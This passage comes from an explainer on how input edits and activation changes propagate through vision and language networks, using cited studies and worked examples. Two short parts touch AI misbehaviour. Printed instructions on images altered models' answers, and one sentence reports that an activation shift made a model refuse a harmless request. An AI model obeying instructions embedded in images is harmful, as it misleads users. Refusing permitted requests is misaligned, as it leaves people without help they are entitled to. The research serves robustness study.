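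They drew the hue factor at random from −0.5 to 0.5. On the usual scale, which *The Shape of Events* (2026) also uses, 1 is a full turn of 360 degrees, so the shifts range from −180 to 180 degrees and cover the whole colour wheel. The average size of the shift is 90 degrees, and only about one in eighteen shifted hues is within 10 degrees of the original. The erased rectangles covered 2 to 33% of the picture, with their centres kept away from its edges.

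Applied one at a time to the validation pictures, the edits lowered accuracy as follows:

| Network | Original | Hue shift | Greyscale | Erased rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.3% | 33.9% | 34.0% | 39.7% |
| VGG11 | 68.9% | 51.6% | 55.0% | 58.7% |
| ResNet18 | 69.7% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 57.1% |

The figures for AlexNet and ResNet18 under hue shifts are within a percentage point of those Mertens and colleagues found by averaging over the whole colour wheel. Shifting the hues harmed all three networks at least as much as removing colour did, and more than removing a rectangle from the image.

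Either edit can preserve or change an image's meaning, so this is not a comparison between a meaning-preserving edit and a meaning-changing one. Erasing a rectangle does not always remove an object, because the rectangle is placed without regard to the image's contents. It may cover the dog, half of the dog or a patch of lawn, and in the last two cases the correct label is still "dog". Most of these hue shifts are far larger than the 10 degrees in the kitchen example, and some would change the correct label for categories that colour helps to define.

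#### Splitting up the variance

To measure what the edits did inside the networks, Kharyuk and colleagues fed in many pictures with randomly chosen edits rather than comparing pairs of pictures. They recorded how much each unit's activation varied and worked out how much of that variation came from each edit.

In an invented example, a unit that responds to red mugs has an activation of 10 for the original kitchen image, 6 after a strong hue shift, and 4 if a rectangle covers the mug, whether or not the hue has shifted. The four combinations of hue (original or shifted) and mug (visible or covered) are equally likely.

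| | No hue shift | Hue shift |
|---|---|---|
| Mug visible | 10 | 6 |
| Mug covered | 4 | 4 |

The average activation is 6, and the variance (the average squared deviation from it) is (16 + 0 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 6. The average is 7 without the hue shift and 5 with it. These two averages have a variance of 1, so the hue shift on its own explains 1/6 of the total variance. The average is 8 with the mug visible and 4 with it covered. These have a variance of 4, so covering the mug on its own explains 4/6. These shares are called first-order Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol.

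The missing 1/6 comes from the interaction between the two edits, because the hue matters only when the mug is visible. An edit's total Sobol index includes all the variance it contributes to, alone or jointly, which is 2/6 for the hue shift and 5/6 for covering. These add up to more than 1 because both include the joint 1/6.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, can be used to divide the joint part between the edits. Each edit's value is the extra variance it explains when the edits are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order. The hue shift explains 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, an average of 1.5 out of 6, or 25%. Covering gets the other 75%. Shapley values also work when the random choices depend on one another, whereas Sobol's decomposition requires them to be independent.

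Kharyuk and colleagues used all three kinds of share. They treated the edits, the order of the edits, the picture's category, and whether the picture came from the training data as sources of variance. Some estimates took more than five million samples per unit.

A share of variance, like relative change, compares the effect of an edit with the variation between pictures. If an edit contributes a variance of 4 at every layer while the picture's category contributes 4 early on and 36 later, the edit's share falls from 50% to 10% although its raw effect is constant. Shares also use squared distances, so if an edit shifts a layer's activations a fifth as far as a new picture would, it accounts for only a few per cent of the variance.

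#### What they found

In layers closer to the output, the edits generally accounted for less of the variance and the category for more, as the simple prediction implied. But Kharyuk and colleagues were surprised to find that sensitivity to an edit sometimes persisted into deep layers and in places increased with depth. For example, one unit after VGG11's last convolutional stage was still strongly sensitive to erasing, and one in the third of ResNet18's four main stages responded to a small blurred oval in a clear spatial pattern.

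Simple linear classifiers could easily tell from a unit's map of sensitivities which edit the map belonged to in the first layers. This became harder with depth, though least so for erasing, which remained recognisable even in the deepest layers. Hue shifts strongly affected both accuracy and activations.

They tested the maps by altering the networks' activations according to each map. If a map marks the activations that depend on hue, this should disrupt the network's handling of hue-shifted pictures more than its handling of others. This broadly held for hue, greyscale, blur and erasing with Shapley values and first-order indices, but mostly did not with total indices.

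Another result shows that erasing a rectangle is very different from removing an object. In AlexNet's final layer, the three categories whose scores were most sensitive to erasing, by the first-order index, were "screen", "television" and "monitor". All three were also among ResNet18's top five. When the researchers amplified AlexNet's erasing-sensitive activations, its predictions moved towards these rectangular categories. The networks were probably responding partly to the new blank rectangle, as well as to the loss of whatever it covered.

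The study can't show whether hue shifts or erasures fade faster, because the two edits were in different sets and an edit's share depends on what else is in its set. A 10% share for hue, measured alongside brightness and contrast, isn't comparable with a 10% share for erasing, measured alongside greyscale and blur. The trends with depth also come largely from inspecting maps, which the researchers advise treating with caution.

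### Edits that change the answer

Rosenfeld and colleagues instead sorted edits by whether they changed the model's answer. They tested vision-language models released between 2023 and 2025 on 27 edited versions of each picture, using edits that should be harmless. They slid the picture sideways by up to 16 pixels (pixels that left one edge reappeared at the other), padded or cropped it by up to 16 pixels, shrank it to 90%, rotated it by 30 degrees, or printed red text across it. They did not test hue shifts.

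| Model | Answers changed, average edit | Pictures with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 23% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 6% | 32% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 7% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 93% |

The last two rows come from a smaller sample of 560 pictures. The figure for GPT-4o is almost entirely due to the red text. Some of that text was an instruction such as "Answer 'No'", which is arguably not a harmless edit. Sliding the picture sideways changed GPT-4o's answer at least once for 19% of pictures.

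The right-hand column depends on how many edits each picture went through, but less than it would if changes struck at random. Each of the eight sideways slides changed about 6% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers. If those changes were random, about 39% of pictures would have had at least one. Only 17% did, so the changes were concentrated in a minority of fragile pictures. The model also tended to get those pictures wrong. It answered 79% of all questions correctly, and 88% of those where no visual edit changed its answer.

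Answers to counting questions were especially unstable. On a second benchmark, at least one of the slides changed the answer to 31% of counting questions, compared with 14% of questions about the scene as a whole. Researchers often use counting questions to test object removal, so a researcher who removes one of four mugs and gets a different answer should check whether sliding the picture by a few pixels would also have changed it.

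#### Inside the models

Rosenfeld and colleagues then assembled hundreds of triples, each with an original image, an edited version that left the model's answer unchanged and one that changed it. At every layer, they computed the Euclidean distance from the original to each edited version, and normalised the distances layer by layer.

Edits that changed the answer moved the activations further on average than edits that didn't, at every layer, including the early ones. Some of this gap may reflect the strength of the edits, because a 30-degree rotation changes more of the picture than a four-pixel slide and is more likely to change the answer.

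For visual edits, the gap narrowed in the last layers, although one would expect it to be widest there because the model must answer "yes" for one picture and "no" for the other. When the researchers reworded the question instead of editing the picture, the gap narrowed and then widened again towards the end.

They describe the narrowing as surprising and do not explain it. A possible reason is that Euclidean distance counts movement in every direction equally. Whether the model outputs "yes" or "no" may depend on a small movement along one direction, which contributes little to the total distance. If so, the distance at the last layers is a poor guide to the model's answer.

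This comparison also differs from the one between the hue shift and the missing mug. Both edits in a triple were meant to preserve the meaning, and the researchers separated them by the model's answer rather than the correct answer. The comparison therefore shows what accompanies an error, but not how a model treats a real change of content.

#### A baseline from unrelated pictures

The distances in those triples have no unrelated pictures to stand beside. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) added that comparison in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, using much the same edits on newer models. For each picture, they measured how far an edit moved the final layer's activations and how far away randomly chosen other pictures were. They summarised the two sets of distances with Cohen's d, a standard statistic:

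Cohen's d = (average distance for the edit − average distance to other pictures) / typical spread of the distances

A large negative Cohen's d means that the edit moved the activations much less than switching to an unrelated picture would, and a value near zero means that it moved them about as far. Relative change divides the same two average distances instead of subtracting them, and ignores the spread. If the average distance is 12 for the edit and 60 between unrelated pictures, the relative change is 0.2 whatever the spread, but Cohen's d is −4.8 if the spread is 10 and −1.6 if it is 30. With a spread of 30, some edited pictures would probably have moved further than the distance between some unrelated pictures.

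Most of their detailed results are for Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest model in its family. When the picture was slid sideways or padded, the cosine similarity between the new activations and the original ones was about 0.99. When text was printed on the picture, the similarity fell to 0.866 on one measure, an angle of 30 degrees. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, but a comparison with other pictures showed that text could move the activations nearly as far as a change of picture, in cases where the answer stayed the same. The larger models were more accurate but no more stable under these edits.

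Wani and colleagues also ran a set of control edits, printing the same box on the picture with an instruction, with random characters or with nothing in it. The instruction changed 19.2% of answers, the random characters 6.4% and the empty box 4.3%. Covering part of the picture therefore explains little of the instruction's effect, and most of the rest comes from the model reading the instruction.

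To detect changes that an overall distance would miss, they added up the squared distances between neighbouring tokens in the grid. This sum changes if an edit scrambles the relations between adjacent patches, even when the average token doesn't move. However, they measured all the distances to other pictures at the last layer, so those distances don't show what happens in earlier layers.

### Looking for the right directions

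If some directions in a layer matter more than others, a researcher can look for the directions in which activations move when an edit changes the meaning but not when an edit preserves it. Two methods published in 2026 do this, the first for sentences and the second for both sentences and pictures.

As another invented example, suppose a layer has only two directions. Along the first, the hue shift moves the activations by 6 and removing the mug moves them by 3. Along the second, the hue shift moves them by 0.5 and the removal by 2. The total distances are about 6.0 and 3.6, so the hue shift looks like the bigger change. But the removal moves the activations four times as far along the second direction, so the layer has encoded the mug's absence even though the total distances don't show it.

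In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) search for such directions in nine language models with between 4 and 16 billion parameters. They use 1,400 starting sentences, each with 20 variants that keep the meaning and 20 that change it. For example, if the starting sentence is "What is the official language of France?", a meaning-preserving variant rewords it, a mild change of meaning asks about the national currency instead, and a drastic one asks about the longest river in South America.

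For each variant, they subtract the activations for the original sentence from those for the variant. They then score each direction v by the ratio

λ(v) = vᵀCv / vᵀPv

C and P are matrices that summarise the differences for the meaning-changing and meaning-preserving variants, respectively. The numerator is the average squared movement along v when the meaning changes, and the denominator is that average when only the wording changes. In the two-direction example, the first direction scores (3/6)² = 0.25 and the second scores (2/0.5)² = 16. Finding the highest-scoring directions is a generalised eigenvalue problem, which is standard in linear algebra.

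With only ten rewordings and thousands of directions, most directions show no movement at all, and dividing by zero makes the score infinite. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the denominator. They also find the directions with half of the variants and test them on the other half, because a search over thousands of directions will turn up some that look good by luck.

In their example from a Llama model, the highest scores rose with depth, and the separation was strongest in the middle and late layers. To test whether the directions affect the model's behaviour, they replaced the part of a sentence's activations along those directions with that of another sentence. They used KL divergence to measure how much this changed the model's next-word predictions. KL divergence is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they diverge. It was 0.03 to 0.05, depending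 on the model, when the replacement came from a rewording, 0.34 to 0.43 when it came from a variant with a different meaning, and almost 1 when it came from an unrelated group of sentences.

The part of the activations outside the chosen directions also affects the models' predictions. When Dasgupta and colleagues swapped only this part, the divergence was 0.12 to 0.15 for a rewording and about the same for a change of meaning. Rewording therefore does affect the predictions, through the part that the method classifies as irrelevant. The researchers acknowledge that this part probably still contains some meaning. Their method also finds separate directions for each starting sentence, so it hasn't produced a general map of meaning in any model.

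#### From sentences to pictures

Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, extended the approach to three vision transformers, namely ViT-B/16 (an ordinary classifier), DINOv2 and CLIP. They made 10 meaning-preserving and 64 meaning-changing versions of each of 1,000 photographs. The meaning-preserving versions kept the objects, their attributes and their relations. Among the meaning-changing versions, "easy" ones altered one or two objects or attributes, "medium" ones altered three or four elements, and "hard" ones altered several interacting elements or replaced things with similar-looking things. An object's colour is normally one of its attributes, so a strong hue shift might well count as meaning-changing here.

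Their baseline figures for ViT-B/16, before any search for special directions, are the nearest thing in this literature to the two curves of the paired test. They show the average cosine distance between the class token for the original and for each kind of edited picture, at three of the network's twelve layers:

| Layer | Meaning preserved | Easy change | Medium change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
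| 3 | 0.0049 | 0.0033 | 0.0043 | 0.0045 |
| 8 | 0.033 | 0.054 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 0.121 | 0.230 | 0.290 | 0.271 |

At layer 3 of this network, the edits that kept the meaning moved the class token further than any of the edits that changed the meaning. The order reversed somewhere between layers 3 and 8, and by layer 10 the edits that changed the meaning moved the token about twice as far or more.

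The distance for the meaning-preserving edits grew about 25-fold between layers 3 and 10, though it shrank relative to the distance for the edits that changed the meaning. We can't tell whether it also shrank relative to the distance between unrelated photographs without knowing that distance.

Tanvir and Zhong also show that two edits can move a network's activations about equally far but affect its predictions differently. In ViT-B/16, they paired meaning-preserving and meaning-changing edits that moved the activations by Euclidean distances within 10% of each other. In about 11% of those pairs, the meaning-changing edit altered the predictions at least twice as much as the meaning-preserving one. They counted only cases where the meaning-changing edit had the larger effect, so we can't tell from this figure how often the reverse happened.

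Their own method replaces movement with influence. For each edited picture, they calculate how strongly the network's predictions would respond to a small nudge of the activations in any given direction. Fisher information, a quantity from statistics, provides this:

F = Σ p(y) × g(y)g(y)ᵀ

The sum runs over the possible answers y, where p(y) is the probability of each answer and g(y) is the gradient of log p(y), which shows how a small change in each activation would raise or lower that probability. For a small change δ in the activations, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately ½δᵀFδ. They average F separately over each kind of edited picture and look for directions that influence the predictions strongly around the meaning-changing pictures and weakly around the meaning-preserving ones. The ratio has the same form as before, with influence in place of distance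 moved.

The researchers kept the best 16 directions for each photograph and tested them on held-out edits. At layer 3 of ViT-B/16, the cosine distance along those directions was 0.007 for meaning-preserving edits and 0.033 for easy changes of meaning. The changed content was therefore already represented at this early layer, although the overall distance was larger for the meaning-preserving edits. At layer 10, the distances along the chosen directions were 0.04 and 0.76. The earlier, movement-based method still gave the wrong order at layer 3 and improved only modestly on the plain distances at layer 10 (0.07 and 0.21).

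Tanvir and Zhong compared their method with the movement-based one on all three vision transformers by swapping parts of the activations, as in the language experiments. They divided the effect of swapping in a part from a meaning-changing picture by the effect of swapping in one from a meaning-preserving picture. On average, this ratio was 1.6 to 1.9 times as high with their directions as with those of the movement-based method.

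The two methods chose almost entirely different directions. Two random sets of 16 directions in these transformers' 768-dimensional layers would overlap at least as much. The directions that count as carrying meaning therefore depend heavily on whether one looks for where the activations move or for what changes the predictions. In the second case, they also depend on what the model predicts. ViT-B/16's predictions come from a classifier, and a direction irrelevant to its categories could be essential for stating the colour of a mug.

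More detailed swaps at layer 10 of ViT-B/16 gave reason for the same caution as the language-model results. Replacing the part of the activations along the 16 directions with that of a meaning-preserving picture changed the predictions by 0.002 on average, compared with 0.57 for a meaning-changing picture. Replacing everything else with that of a meaning-preserving picture changed them by about 0.21. These figures come from three photographs, each with three levels of difficulty, but they suggest that the network does not disregard meaning-preserving edits.

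To apply the movement-based method to the kitchen, the researcher would need many hue shifts at different angles and several removals. With a single hue-shifted copy, any direction at right angles to the shift's effect shows no movement, so she could make the score as high as she liked and it would prove nothing. She would also have to set aside some edits of each kind to check that the directions she found still separate the two kinds.

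## Why a change fades, persists or grows with depth

In the vision transformer that Tanvir and Zhong tested, even edits that kept the meaning moved the class token much further in later layers than in early ones. This is partly because the class token starts with the same values for every picture, so a difference between two pictures can reach it only through attention and has to grow from zero. Patch tokens and the feature maps of a convolutional network differ from the start, and later layers may increase, reduce or remove that difference.

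### What each component does to a difference

Let a be the activations for the original picture at some layer and a + δ those for the edited copy, so that δ is the difference between them. The next layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W, and adds some constants, b. Its weighted sums for the two pictures differ by

(W(a + δ) + b) − (Wa + b) = Wδ

The constants and a cancel, leaving only the weights and the difference. Whether the difference grows or shrinks depends on its direction. If the weights triple the first number and halve the second, a difference of (1, 0) becomes (3, 0), while (0, 1) becomes (0, 0.5). Weights can also remove a difference completely. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour doesn't respond to a change that brightens both equally.

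A rectified unit replaces negative numbers with zero, so it can shrink the difference between its weighted sums for two pictures but never enlarge it. If the sum is positive for both pictures, the difference passes through unchanged. If the sum is negative for both, the unit outputs zero both times and the difference is lost. If an edit raises the sum from −0.3 to 0.2, the output rises by 0.2 rather than 0.5.

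Pooling combines neighbouring activations into one. Average pooling, like averaging over tokens, dilutes a local change but preserves a uniform one, so it can shrink the effect of removing the mug more than the effect of the hue shift. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each group, so changes to the others disappear unless one of them becomes the largest.

Normalisation rescales a layer's activations, for example by dividing them by their vector length. The activations (3, 4) have length 5 and become (0.6, 0.8). If an edit lowers the 3 to 0, the result is (0, 1), so the second activation rises from 0.8 to 1 even though the edit left the 4 unchanged. A local change can therefore spread to units it did not originally affect. Normalisation also makes a given difference have a larger effect when the activations are small.

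With a skip connection, also known as a residual connection, a layer that computes F(a) passes on a + F(a), and the difference becomes

δ + F(a + δ) − F(a)

The old difference δ survives intact unless F adds something that cancels it.

Layers in language models often seem to cancel part of what earlier layers add. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared what successive layers add to this running total in seven families of models. In five of them, each layer's addition tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. At that similarity, if the two additions are equally long, the later one removes about a fifth of the earlier one. The pattern was absent early in training and appeared later. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's addition, the next layer's correction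 changed roughly in proportion.

If a harmless edit caused an earlier layer of such a model to add something, a later layer would probably remove part of it. But the layers cancelled only some directions and reinforced others, and GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lacked the pattern. Vision transformers may lack it too, since Patrawala and colleagues cite earlier work in which the layers' additions mostly pointed in the same direction.

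### A network with two inputs

A small invented network shows how these parts can combine to ignore one edit and respond to another. Its inputs are s, the strength of the evidence for a mug's shape, and c, the mug's colour on some numerical scale. Both feed two rectified units, in which colour has opposite effects:

plus unit = max(0, s + 0.5c − 1)

minus unit = max(0, s − 0.5c − 1)

The output is the sum of the two units.

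| | s | c | Plus unit | Minus unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Small colour change | 2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Mug removed | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large colour change | 2 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |

While both units are on, their sum is (s + 0.5c − 1) + (s − 0.5c − 1) = 2s − 2, which doesn't depend on c. The small colour change alters the two units by equal and opposite amounts, so the sum stays at 2.0. Removing the mug turns both units off, so the sum falls to 0.

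With s at 2, the cancellation works until c reaches 2. Beyond that, the minus unit stays at zero while the plus unit keeps rising. At c = 2.4 the sum is 2.2, which means the colour change now affects it, so the network is invariant to colour only within a limited range.

That range depends on the rest of the picture. Suppose something half hides the mug, so s is only 1.2. The minus unit now switches off at c = 0.4, so the same small colour change, from 0.2 to 0.6, raises the sum from 0.4 to 0.5. A hue shift that fades completely in one photograph can therefore reach the output in another.

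The two units also keep the colour information that their sum discards. With s at 2, subtracting the minus unit from the plus unit gives c, which is 0.2 for the original and 0.6 after the small change. A second output could identify the colour by subtracting the units, while the first was unaffected by it.

### What composition guarantees

*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) states two facts, both with short proofs, about networks built from successive parts. Let f₁ be the early layers and f₂ the rest, so the network computes f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)), and let T be an edit.

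One fact is that if the early layers are exactly invariant to T, then so is the whole network. Invariance of the early layers means that f₁(Tx) = f₁(x). Applying f₂ to both sides gives

f(Tx) = f₂(f₁(Tx)) = f₂(f₁(x)) = f(x)

The later layers receive the same numbers for both pictures, so they can't produce different ones.

A whole network can also be invariant even though its early layers are not. The two-input network is an example. Suppose T reverses the sign of c. This swaps the outputs of the plus and minus units, which changes the hidden layer from 1.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 1.1. Their sum is the same in either order, for every value of s and c, so the network's output is exactly invariant.

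A difference erased at one layer stays erased only if later layers receive all their input through that layer. A skip connection around the layer can carry the difference past it, and so can the extra points at which visual features enter Qwen3-VL. In a transformer, the difference can also return from other tokens. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* that the state of a language model's last token doesn't determine what happens next, because later layers also draw on the other tokens. The same holds for a class token. If a hue shift's effect vanished from it at layer 6, attention could bring the effect back from the patch tokens at layer 7.

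The erasure also has to be exact, as Kvinge and colleagues stress, but in practice it rarely is. If a layer leaves a thousandth of the difference and later weights multiply it by a thousand, the difference returns to its original size. A hue curve that falls close to zero halfway through the network can therefore rise again.

### Networks with random weights

Theory can say how differences behave on average in networks that nobody has trained yet. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, analysed very wide networks with random weights and constants. When a small random difference passes through one layer, its squared length changes on average by the factor

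χ = σ² × average of φ′(z)²

Here σ² sets the typical size of the weights, φ is the function each unit applies to its weighted sum z, and φ′ is the slope of φ. Large weights amplify differences between inputs, and φ shrinks them where it is flat.

If χ is below 1, the network is in an ordered regime, and any two inputs become more alike with depth. If χ is above 1, the regime is chaotic, and nearby inputs move apart. Small departures from 1 compound, so over 20 layers a χ of 0.9 shrinks a small difference to about 35% of its original length, and a χ of 1.1 enlarges it about 2.6 times. The growth in the chaotic regime eventually stops, because every pair of inputs settles at the same degree of similarity.

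In the ordered regime, the distances between all pictures shrink towards zero together, so the relative change caused by an edit levels off instead of vanishing. In the chaotic regime, an edited copy ends up as far from its original as an unrelated picture is, so the relative change approaches 1 for every edit, even a harmless one.

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, worked out how deep a difference can travel. The similarity of two inputs approaches its final value in proportion to e^(−l/ξ), where l is the number of layers and ξ is a depth scale. In the ordered regime,

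ξ = −1 / ln χ

which gives about 9.5 layers for a χ of 0.9 and about 99.5 for a χ of 0.99. At the boundary between order and chaos, ξ is infinite. They then trained networks of many depths on handwritten digits and small photographs, and found that training worked only when the depth was not much greater than ξ. If all pictures look alike by the time they reach the output, training has nothing to work with.

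These results come from plain networks without convolutions, skip connections or attention, and the theory assumes infinite width. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) suggests that infinite width is a good starting point for understanding networks of practical size. The more serious limitation is that the theory tracks only the overall similarity of two inputs. If the recoloured kitchen and the kitchen without the mug start out equally similar to the original, they remain so at every depth of a wide random network. Any consistently stronger response to the missing mug than to the recolouring has to come from training or from the network's design.

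### Random noise in trained networks

Training changes how differences propagate through a network. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) trained a VGG-19 network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They added random noise to the input of one layer at a time, scaled to 10% of that input's length, and tracked it through the layers above. The noise shrank rapidly relative to the activations as it passed through the higher layers.

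Their explanation is that the weights stretch the directions that real pictures use much more than they stretch most others. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so most of it misses the favoured ones. For a single matrix of weights M and a signal x, they prove that the average squared noise in the output, relative to the squared signal, is

‖M‖² ‖x‖² / ‖Mx‖²

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, and every component of the noise has a typical size equal to the length of x. The ratio is small when M stretches x strongly.

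Suppose a layer's weights stretch one of 100 directions tenfold and leave the other 99 unchanged. A signal of length 1 along the stretched direction comes out with length 10. Noise of length 0.1, spread evenly, has a component of 0.01 in each direction and comes out with length √((10 × 0.01)² + 99 × 0.01²), or about 0.14. The noise has grown, but it has fallen from 10% of the signal's length to 1.4%.

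Arora and colleagues also found that this alignment between signal and weights improved greatly during training, especially in the higher layers. It was weaker in an AlexNet trained on randomly shuffled labels, which had memorised its training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. The damping of noise thus seems to depend on the network having learned something real about the pictures.

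Photographs naturally differ in colour, so a hue shift, unlike random noise, is likely to move the activations along directions that the network uses. It may therefore not fade with depth, even though random noise does.

### Tiny changes chosen to grow

A searcher who knows the favoured directions can put all of a tiny change into them. In the 100-direction example, a difference of length 0.1 along the favoured direction comes out with length 1, about seven times the length of the random noise at the output.

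Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a wrong answer. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made a network with two hidden layers misread every handwritten digit in its training set. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3, about five times as large as the changes they found, caused errors on only 5% of the digits. Changes averaging about 0.0065 per pixel, which people can hardly see, made AlexNet label various photographs "ostrich".

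To see how much such growth a network allows, Szegedy and colleagues calculated the most that each of AlexNet's eight layers of weights could stretch any difference. The limits ranged from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth. Their product, ignoring pooling and normalisation, allows a difference to grow about 790,000 times. A real difference need not grow nearly this much. To do so, it would have to leave every layer pointing in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and no rectified unit could delete any of it. Szegedy and colleagues therefore take small limits to rule out such growth, but don't take large limits as proof that it happens.

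A disturbance can grow with depth without changing the network's answer. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* includes photographs in which changing one pixel produced a disturbance that spread strongly through the network, yet the answer stayed the same. The network's confidence fell from 99% to 52% in one photograph, but only from 100% to 99% in another where the disturbance spread in a similar way. Across 1,000 attempts, of which 318 succeeded, the average size of the disturbance in each layer was about the same for successes and failures.

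### Size and direction

Hu and colleagues give a general proof that the size of a difference can't determine its effect. Suppose that a difference δ enters a block of layers and leaves as kδ + r, where k is a number and r is at right angles to δ. Its squared length on leaving is

k²‖δ‖² + ‖r‖²

Replacing r by −r leaves this length unchanged. But an output that is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights g, changes by k(g·δ) + g·r with r and by k(g·δ) − g·r with −r. Unless g·r is zero, the two differences affect the output differently, even though they have the same size and the same growth.

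The size of the internal difference still matters a lot in practice. The researchers took 500 multiple-choice questions, each with six rewrites that were meant to keep the same answer. The language model Qwen3-32B got 193 of 2,394 rewrites wrong, counting only questions it had answered correctly in their original form. The researchers predicted these failures from three numbers: how clearly the model had preferred the right answer to the original question, how large the internal difference was on entering a chosen block of layers, and how much it grew there. Given one failed and one harmless rewrite, the failed one had the higher predicted risk about 95% of the time. For Gemma 4 31B, the figure was 91%.

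The direction of a change also had effects that these three numbers don't measure. On new questions, Hu and colleagues shifted the output of one attention component of Qwen3-32B along the direction from the rewritten question to the original. This repaired 13 of 27 failures, while shifts of the same size in random directions repaired none in 108 attempts. The result is tentative, because an earlier version of the method had shown no clear overall benefit. The harmful direction also seemed to vary with the context. When they rearranged the answer options in a follow-up, 28 of 32 harmful rewrites caused a failure in only one of the four arrangements.

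Different edits can also affect a network's layers in different ways. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed six kinds of damage to text, including typos and shuffled words, through GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. Each kind produced its own pattern of internal changes, and measures of the output captured these patterns only partly.

### Resistance up to a boundary

The two-input network did not respond to colour changes until they passed a limit. Language models behave similarly when researchers alter their activations directly. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated the last token's activations in random directions in an early layer of a small GPT-2 model. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they rotated randomly generated activations instead, the predictions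 began to change as soon as the angle increased from zero.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, gradually changed a model's activations from those for one text to those for another. When the texts were unrelated, the output stayed close to the output for the first text, then jumped close to the output for the second and stayed there. When the texts were nearly identical, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a steady rate. In untrained models the output changed steadily throughout, and the jumps became sharper as models grew larger or trained for longer. Several model families behaved this way, but Gemma did not.

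*Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced the jumps to particular components of GPT-2 Large. Each layer made the flat stretches a little flatter and sharpened the boundary between them. Freezing the outputs of the feedforward blocks, which process each token separately, removed the flat stretches, but freezing the attention blocks did not. The flat stretches also remained in a version of the model without normalisation. This fits the two-input network, where the limit comes from a unit switching off, although GPT-2 uses a smoother function than a rectified unit.

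Superposition may explain this resistance. It is the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. Each active feature then produces faint false signals in many others, which the network has to suppress before they build up. The same mechanism would suppress a random change, which is spread thinly over many features, but a change concentrated on one feature would get through sooner.

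Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction in six language models. They obtained likely feature directions from pairs of sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Then they altered the activations along one such direction, or along a mixture of two, and modelled the effect as depending on

w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ

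where v₁ and v₂ are the distances moved along the two directions and w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them. If p is 2, neither direction is special. If p is above 2, a change has more effect when it is concentrated on one direction than when it is split between them. They found a p of about 2.3 for the feature directions and about 2 for random ones.

The preference is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive features, a p of 2.3 means that an even mixture must be only about 5% larger than a pure change to have the same effect. One of the six models was a Gemma model, so Gemma may be less of an exception than it seemed.

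Insensitivity alone could explain a flat stretch, but Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) report signs in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that later layers actively undo unusual changes. They generated artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as real ones. Real activations generally lengthened moderately at each layer, whereas the artificial ones often shortened at first. Over the next several layers, the artificial ones behaved more like real ones, which suggests that the layers had moved them back towards the normal range.

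They also found that pairs of real activations usually had a zone between them where the layers stretched small differences instead of compressing them. Crossing such a zone can change what a model does. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, shifting a single token's activations from the compliance region to the refusal region made the model refuse a harmless request.

If image networks work in the same way, the change caused by a 10-degree hue shift might stay within one region and fade, while the change caused by removing the mug might cross a boundary and grow. But these experiments directly altered the activations of language models, so they don't establish this for image networks. Editing an input can produce only some of the possible changes in a hidden layer (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026, *APEX*). For a small edit ε, the change is approximately Jε, where the matrix J describes how much each activation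 changes with each pixel. A hue shift may therefore move the activations in quite different directions from a random rotation.

Ren and colleagues added random noise to the activations at every layer of image classifiers and found that some images resisted it more than others. In a ResNet-18, a typical photograph of a horse kept its label in most runs at a noise level of 0.2, while an unusual one switched to "bird" or "airplane" at lower levels. A researcher could look for a boundary in the kitchen example by using the method of Janiak and colleagues to move gradually from the activations for the picture with the mug to those for the picture without it. If the output held steady and then jumped, the two pictures would probably lie in different regions. She could then repeat the test with the hue shift.

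## What a changed or unchanged activation shows

Suppose that the researcher has drawn both curves for the kitchen. At one late layer, the relative change is 0.03 for the hue shift and 0.6 for the removal of the mug. She may conclude that the layer ignores hue, because its activations hardly changed, and that it represents the mug, because they changed a lot. Both conclusions could be right, but they depend on three premises that these numbers don't establish:

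1. The edit isolates one factor, so only the hue changes or only the mug disappears.
2. The measure captures what later layers can read.
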